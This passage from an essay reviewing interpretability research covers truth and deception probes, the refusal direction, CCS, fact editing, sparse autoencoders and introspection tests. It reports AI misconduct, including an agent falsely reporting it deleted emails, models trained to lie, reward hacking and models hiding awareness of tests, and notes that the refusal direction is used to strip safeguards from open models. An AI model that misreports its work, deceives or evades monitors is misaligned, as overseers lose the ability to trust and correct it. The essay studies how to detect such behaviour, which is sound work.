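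Sabry and Belz's choice of heads is another problem. They took the top 2% of heads in each layer, but a layer had only 12 to 24 heads. This meant selecting one head from every layer, even if the layer had no induction head. In the largest natural-text model, only 12 of the 30 selected heads had a positive copying score. They also did not exclude function-vector heads, which matter for this kind of task.

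The ablations are therefore weak evidence about which model depends more on induction. But the exercises didn't improve few-shot accuracy. That result doesn't rely on the ablations, and it matters more to a developer. Sabry and Belz studied one simple kind of exercise in fairly small models with contexts of 1,024 tokens, so richer exercises or longer contexts might give a different result.

Sabry and Belz describe how Zisman and colleagues deliberately built induction heads into agents that learn from rewards, which made learning more stable and reduced the amount of data the agents needed. This is an engineering use of the idea, although an installed head is different from one that a language model develops by itself.

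### The refusal direction as a measuring instrument

The refusal direction has helped explain a problem with a common kind of safety test. Developers often measure hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and people sometimes treat the scores as evidence about how safely a model behaves. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the same questions with and without answer options. The models refused a substantial share of the questions when there were no options, but almost never refused when there were. Given options, they were about as accurate on the questions they would otherwise have refused as on the rest.

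Counting refusals is enough to show that a model refuses less often when a question comes with answer options. The refusal direction helped determine whether the model still produces a refusal signal that the answer format overrides, or whether the signal never forms. In Llama, adding answer options to refused questions cut their similarity to the refusal direction by about two-thirds, to below 0.04. That is close to the level for harmless prompts, so the signal had mostly failed to form.

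Epifantsev and colleagues then removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer letter. The probability that Llama would open with a refusal token rose from less than 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads from the same layers changed little. The effect was partial, since the correct letter still had a probability of about 0.64. The evidence from Qwen3 was weaker throughout. Still, the study gives a good reason not to use a multiple-choice score to measure whether a model would refuse.

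There has been less progress on defenses. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that amplifying a model's harmfulness signal when it was weak made the model refuse more harmful requests disguised by adversarial text, but that work came before the refusal direction was found and so didn't result from it. Neel Nanda has since named a Meta paper on protecting models against removal of the direction as one of his favorite follow-ups. To be worth deploying, a defense of this kind would have to improve on ordinary safety training and on separate classifiers that read the conversation.

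*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* had more than 400 citations by the time of Nanda's later comment on it, making it Nanda's most cited paper from MATS, the training program where the project began. For a while, people often named it when Nanda asked what had drawn them into interpretability. According to Nanda, it inspired at least some research inside every frontier laboratory. People have also used the finding to remove safeguards from open models, though Nanda had not expected much demand for this. Nanda guesses that the paper's influence on research outweighs its other effects, and concludes that a compelling application matters a great deal.

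This is a supervisor's account of a successful project, and most of it concerns the attention the paper received rather than results. Some of that attention was misplaced, since Nanda often meets people who wrongly think the paper introduced steering. But the account does show that the direction was useful as a research tool and for teaching the subject. Evidence that it improved a deployed safety system is much harder to find.

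### Truth probes as lie detectors

The most obvious use of truth directions is lie detection. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Did you lie?* (2026), such probes had detected prompted lies well, with some success on data unlike their training data. Lie detection would matter most, however, for a highly capable model that had acquired a hidden goal during training and lied to protect it, rather than for a model prompted to lie.

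*Did you lie?* compares two activation probes with a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and a method that uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. It tested them on prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four methods worked better on more capable models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar trend for probes alone. Its probes were no more accurate than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% accurate in models above 7 billion, and more than 90% accurate in versions trained to reason at length.

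Researchers trained models to lie and checked that the models still represented the truth. The four methods did much worse on these models, so the trend with model capability is encouraging only for lies that models are prompted to tell.

### What activations add to the text

To be useful, a probe has to detect something that a reader of the reply would miss. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures this in four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. The detectors were small neural networks that received the question and the reply but not those instructions. Some also received token probabilities, and some received activations from one or more layers. The table gives average AUROC.

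| Information available | 100 transcripts for training | 3,000 transcripts for training |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Activations clearly helped the detectors, especially when training data were scarce. Detectors trained on 100 transcripts with activations did slightly better than those trained on 3,000 without them. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and including more layers typically added 0.01 or less to the score. The benefit varied a lot between models. From the reply text alone, the detectors scored 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so full access to activations could add 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma.

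These numbers are for the kind of lie used in training. The same detectors were also tested on three new kinds. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a question when the user said they meant harm. In the second, a harmful context led the model to change the answer it gave in neutral conditions. In the third, a model claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With all the data and full access to activations, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the changed answers, it was 0.49 in Llama and 0.47 in Mistral, which is no better than chance.

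The detector's performance on new kinds of lies was steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined slightly, while its performance on the familiar kind kept improving. A developer who tested it only on familiar lies would see only improvement and keep adding data. One likely explanation for the decline is that the activations partly reflect the instruction to deceive, which is missing when a lie arises in some other way.

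### What the probes detect instead of lies

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found more direct evidence that probes learn the wrong thing. They gave models personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on the answers. Many failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the persona was the same for both. Many of the probes strongly tracked whether the model was following its instructions or how likely the reply was as text. The second problem is familiar from Marks and Tegmark's control, which had surprisingly large effects in LLaMA-2.

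A model that plays a conspiracy theorist and denies the moon landing says something false, but it may be doing what the user asked, so it isn't obvious whether a lie detector should flag it. Before choosing training data, a developer has to decide whether the detector should look for falsehood, intent to mislead or failure to follow instructions, because a single score can't serve all three purposes.

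More varied training data can fix some probe failures. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the writing style changed. After training on several styles, they averaged about 0.98 even on styles not in the training data. A single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, so a good deception probe may have little in common with the single truth direction that started this work. Boxo and colleagues similarly found that from 20 to nearly 100 directions carried information about deception, depending on the model.

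Sycophantic lies, which truth probes had also missed, may need the same treatment. That would help with every kind of lie that someone has already collected examples of, but it's much less clear how to handle the kinds that no one has collected.

Some results are favorable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that a model does not put into words. The probes, some of them nonlinear, read six layers from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. If this result extends to lies that nobody induced on purpose, it would be an important exception to the pattern.

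### Why a high AUROC may not be enough

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a monitor has to use one. Most replies are honest, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie and a detector flags 1% of honest replies. Among 100,000 replies, it would raise 999 false alarms. Even if it caught all 100 lies, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

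*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much an excellent AUROC can leave out. The benchmark gives AI agents realistic tasks that put them under pressure, for example through a file that turns out to be empty or a notice that conflicts with the user's request, and compares their reports with what they did. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries before deleting any email, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

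A linear probe for detecting these false reports had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. The table shows how many of the 37 the probe caught at different thresholds.

| False positives per honest turn | Falsifying runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

The false-positive rates understate how many honest runs would be flagged, because they are measured per turn while catches are counted per run. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 18% of honest 20-turn runs, and a 5% rate would flag about 64%. Alarms within a run are probably correlated, so the true figures may be lower, but a reviewer would still have to check far more than 1% of honest runs. The share caught is also uncertain because there were only 37 positive runs.

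The researchers replayed each transcript in which Gemini wrote a false report through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used the probes to read that model's activations. This makes the method usable on closed models, but it can only detect what the second model picks up from the transcript. A fair baseline would be to ask the second model directly whether the report was false.

### What laboratories use now

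Frontier laboratories run tools that read activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors its models inside the company. The later layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally people. A probe at Layer 0 can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, as long as the later layers can handle the volume of activity it flags.

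Anthropic has moved its interpretability research toward similar work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now favors research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool that translates activations into text. Anthropic used the tool to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so.

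Researchers use simple linear probes for the same problem. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Anthropic used one to estimate how often Claude Mythos represented that it was in a test. The estimates ranged from 8% to 17%. The explainer also warns against training a model to avoid whatever a probe detects, because training may move the concept to where the probe no longer detects it.

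Researchers have also used probes to look for cheating and misuse. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games its grading instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes work on misuse by users that combined probes with language-model classifiers, which reduced both computation and errors. A probe requires almost no extra computation because the model already produces the activations it uses.

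Researchers used linear probes before any of the three findings, and Nanda recalls that by 2024 it was already standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. The truth and refusal studies made such tools better understood and better known, but the three findings should not be credited with making these systems possible.

Self-assessment is a strong alternative to probes for detecting misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude gets a short instruction after each response to assess whether the conversation was potentially harmful. Like probes, this takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has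 used it since June 2026, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it can't be compared directly with the results for lie detectors. Self-assessment also depends on the model answering honestly. That may be acceptable when a user is under suspicion, but it's a poor way to catch a model that lies, which is the task where a reliable probe would be most valuable.

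## Compare with demonstrations that did not hold up

All three findings that held up were easy to repeat, but that may not distinguish them from findings that failed. If 90% of all interpretability demonstrations are just as easy to repeat, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three picked at random all will be. To tell whether a feature distinguishes sound findings, one also has to know how often unsound findings have it.

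Four other demonstrations also drew wide attention and had real evidence behind them. In three of them, the most ambitious claim later failed to hold up. The findings of the fourth, on introspection, have so far extended only partly beyond one developer's models.

### A truth probe without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a truth probe that needs no labels, because nobody can label statements that humans can't check. They called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has four steps:

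1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the activations for both versions, and subtract the average for all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to turn the activations into two probabilities of being true, p₁ for the "Yes" version and p₂ for the "No" version.
4. Adjust the probe to minimize the loss

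L = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a model are likely to have it.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS probes trained on one dataset usually worked on others. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. But the researchers never intervened on the probe's direction or compared it with a random one. Their results also gave reason for caution,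 because a standard method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most reached 70.1%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Suppose half the questions contain the word "Banana" and the rest contain "Shed". A probe could output p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 for every "Banana" question, and the reverse for every "Shed" question. Its loss would be (1 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 0, the lowest possible. The same argument works for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

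The proof shows only that such a probe would be optimal, and training might still find a truth-tracking probe first. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many training runs produced probes that sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout.

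Fabien Roger had already supplied the missing baseline in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. On some easy datasets, random probes averaged 75%, partly because the scoring reverses any probe that falls below 50%. Roger also measured the loss on new questions. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every input has a loss of 0.2, and CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that but still classified accurately, so their accuracy did not come from consistency. One of the original researchers replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth. That is fair, and CCS clearly finds something, but without the baseline it had looked more impressive than it was.

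CCS still works when truth is the main difference between the two versions of each question. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran it from 30 random starting points on Llama 2 7B. It averaged 99% on statements about cities but only 54% on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. They also found that the second term of the loss pulls the probe toward directions where activations vary a lot, which helps explain why it picks up prominent features.

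Adding labels from easy tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and other methods, including a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's "larger" statements. The task was to pick the correct solution to a math problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Truth probes that survived other tests can therefore share some of the weakness that discredited CCS.

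### Finding a fact in order to change it

Researchers had intervened much more thoroughly on stored facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer. The third adds the same noise but restores one saved activation from the first run. The effect of that activation is

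effect = P(correct answer, with the activation restored) − P(correct answer, with noise only).

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks seemed to be responsible, because restoring earlier layers no longer helped when Meng and colleagues froze those blocks in their noisy state.

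They then used this result to build an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the pattern for a subject retrieves a new answer. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Few interpretability results of that period combined a causal experiment, a check on the path and a working application.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing finds there. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits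 worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success. The ROME results alone could be questioned because ROME averaged above 96% success at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

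Meng and colleagues had partly anticipated this by conjecturing that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. The assumption that tracing a fact shows where to edit it did not hold up. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a more general warning. In their example, optimized edits at random places in a model were as effective as retraining the whole model.

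Editing itself also looks less successful than it did. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edited models on ordinary question answering and found substantial limitations, including severe problems after many sequential edits. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), even the best methods often succeed through shortcuts, and tests with negated statements expose these shortcuts.

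As Hase and colleagues say, causal tracing still gives information about where a model carries a fact while it processes a sentence. Other ways of locating facts may be more useful for editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. Edits to the lookup components held up better when researchers changed the question format or tried to retrain the fact into the model.

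### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a learned direction, and all but a few of the strengths *f* are zero. Each direction with its strength is called a feature, and researchers hoped to use readable features to detect and control what a model does.

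Experiments gave striking evidence that individual features affect a model's behavior. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on many models, but they mostly judged the autoencoders by reconstruction accuracy and readability, not by comparing them with other tools on practical tasks.

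In 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes built on sparse autoencoders with ordinary methods. They chose conditions in which readable features ought to help, such as scarce data, mislabeled examples and test data unlike the training data. The sparse autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after its own disappointing tests.

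In a reply the same year, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that these tests had used sparse autoencoders for the wrong job. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can train a probe for it directly. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. This defense is reasonable but narrower than the original hope, and it needs to be tested by comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of exploring data.

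Some of what sparse autoencoders find is stable across training runs. One independent researcher trained three on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random starting point. All three had a feature near the top of the ranking that responded when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. Removing the 50 features most related to copying lowered copying accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the autoencoder. Removing 50 random features from the first autoencoder lowered it by less than 1 point. However, the individual features differed between the three autoencoders, so a claim about one numbered feature may not hold after retraining.

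### Asking a model about an injected concept

Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), tested whether Claude models can report a change to their own activations. Lindsey computed a direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the residual stream. The prompt explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. To pass, the model had to

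- say that it detected an injection,
- name the right concept,
- do so before its own text could have given the concept away, and
- remain coherent.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of trials. Other Claude models did worse, and versions without chat training never passed. The design rules out some obvious alternative explanations. Trials without an injection show whether a model tends to say yes regardless, and the timing rule prevents it from inferring the answer from what it has already written.

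An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B, using two of Lindsey's concepts. The model passed none of the 400 trials with an injection and gave no false alarms in the 80 trials without one. At low injection strengths, it wrote normally and never mentioned the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept but wrote nonsense, such as long strings of the word "caps".

Llama's failures are unlikely to be due to chance. If it passed 20% of the time at one of the tested settings, the probability of no passes in 20 trials would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The researcher also tried other layers and finer steps in strength. But the compressed model might have behaved differently from the full one, and two concepts are a small sample. The result is strong evidence against the claim that any large chat model can do this, but much weaker evidence against Lindsey's claim about Claude.

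Partial replications suggest that open models have some of the ability. Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models can report that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Another group measured small shifts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's probability of answering yes. The internal signal was strong in late layers but dropped sharply before the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests this happens because some features carry evidence of the injection while others act as gates that keep it out of the answer. Suppressing the gates made detection more common. The gates may be related to the refusal direction. If so, training a model to refuse could also make it deny injections that it represents internally.

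A model may also say yes more often because of a general bias toward agreement. One prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by telling the model that half of the trials contain an injection and requiring it to choose between two answers, so guessing has a known success rate. It is still unclear whether the introspection results hold up.

### Seven demonstrations and six checks

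The table scores each demonstration only on the early studies behind it, done before later researchers tested it. "Unlike data" gets a "Yes" only if the early researchers used cases that separate the claimed effect from something that usually accompanies it. New examples of a similar kind count as "Partly".

| Demonstration | Measurement | Causal intervention | Controls for rival explanations | Unlike data | Several models | Cheap to reproduce |
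|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal direction | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Truth directions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| CCS | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Locating facts to edit them | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders as practical tools | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
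| Introspection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Several of these scores are debatable. Induction heads get "Partly" for intervention because Olsson and colleagues removed heads only in small models. Truth directions get the same score because the probable-text control also had large effects. Introspection gets "Partly" for ease of reproduction because outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude.

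No column in the table separates the three demonstrations that held up from the four that did not. Three of the four that did not hold up had a clear causal intervention, compared with only one of the three that did. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on a wider range of model designs than Marks and Tegmark used for truth directions, yet only the truth directions result held up. CCS and fact editing both had public code but did not hold up.

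If "Partly" counts as half a point, each demonstration that held up scores 5 out of 6, and the others score between 3.5 and 4.5. This difference depends on close judgments. Meng and colleagues reported results for other models in an appendix, so a more generous scorer could give them a "Yes" for several models and raise their total to 5. Anyone scoring these cases today also knows how they turned out, which can easily influence the choice between "Partly" and "Yes".

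### How much a passed check should count

A hypothetical calculation shows why a demonstration can pass good checks and still fail. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new demonstrations are sound, so the prior chance is 30%. A first check passes 90% of sound findings and 30% of unsound ones. Then 270 sound and 210 unsound findings pass, and the chance that a passing finding is sound is

270 / (270 + 210) = 56%.

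The check is useful, but nearly half of the findings that pass it are still wrong. Failing it is more informative than passing it, because only 30 of the 520 findings that fail (about 6%) are sound.

A second check passes 80% of sound findings and 20% of unsound ones. If it is independent of the first, 216 of the 270 sound findings and 42 of the 210 unsound ones pass both:

216 / (216 + 42) = 84%.

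Independence here means that, among unsound findings, passing the first check makes passing the second no more likely. That often isn't true, because the same flaw can get a finding through both. Suppose the second check still passes 20% of all 700 unsound findings, which is 140, but 126 of those are among the 210 that passed the first check. The result is then

216 / (216 + 126) = 63%.

| Evidence | Chance that the finding is sound |
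|---|---|
| Before any check | 30% |
| Passed the first check | 56% |
| Passed both, independent checks | 84% |
| Passed both, correlated checks | 63% |

The second check now adds 7 percentage points instead of 28. If it passed exactly the same findings as the first, it would add nothing.

CCS's transfer between datasets and its resistance to misleading prompts were not fully independent evidence. In both tests, the correct answer was probably the most prominent difference within each pair, so a method that finds whatever is prominent could pass both. Adding "Banana" and "Shed" was a more independent check because it made something other than the answer prominent. Similarly, ROME's success was weak evidence for causal tracing, because edits would have succeeded at most layers regardless of the tracing results.

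The 30%, 90% and other rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for interpretability.

### Selection by fame

All seven demonstrations are famous, and researchers are more likely to test famous results because they want to extend or refute them. An obscure result may go years without anyone confirming or correcting it. The share of famous demonstrations that held up is therefore weak evidence of the share of all demonstrations that would.

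Selecting famous cases can even create a false pattern. Imagine 100 demonstrations, of which half are striking and half are sound, with no relation between the two traits. Then 25 are both, 25 are only striking, 25 are only sound, and 25 are neither. Suppose a demonstration becomes famous if it has at least one of the traits. Half of the 50 famous striking demonstrations are sound, but all 25 of the famous plain ones are, because a plain demonstration becomes famous only if it is sound. Someone who studied only famous cases would conclude that striking demonstrations are less reliable, although in the full set they are just as reliable as plain ones.

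There are also very few cases. If a coin toss decided whether each of seven demonstrations had some feature, there would be a 1 in 128 chance that all three that held up had it and none of the other four did. But a researcher can think of many features, such as team size, year or type of model. Among 100 unrelated features, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is 54%.

Researchers have also had about five years to find problems with the work on induction heads, but only about one year for concept injection. Whether a demonstration held up also depends on which version of its claim one judges. The claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning in large models failed as clearly as the claim that CCS finds what a model knows, yet a narrow version of CCS still works on suitable data.
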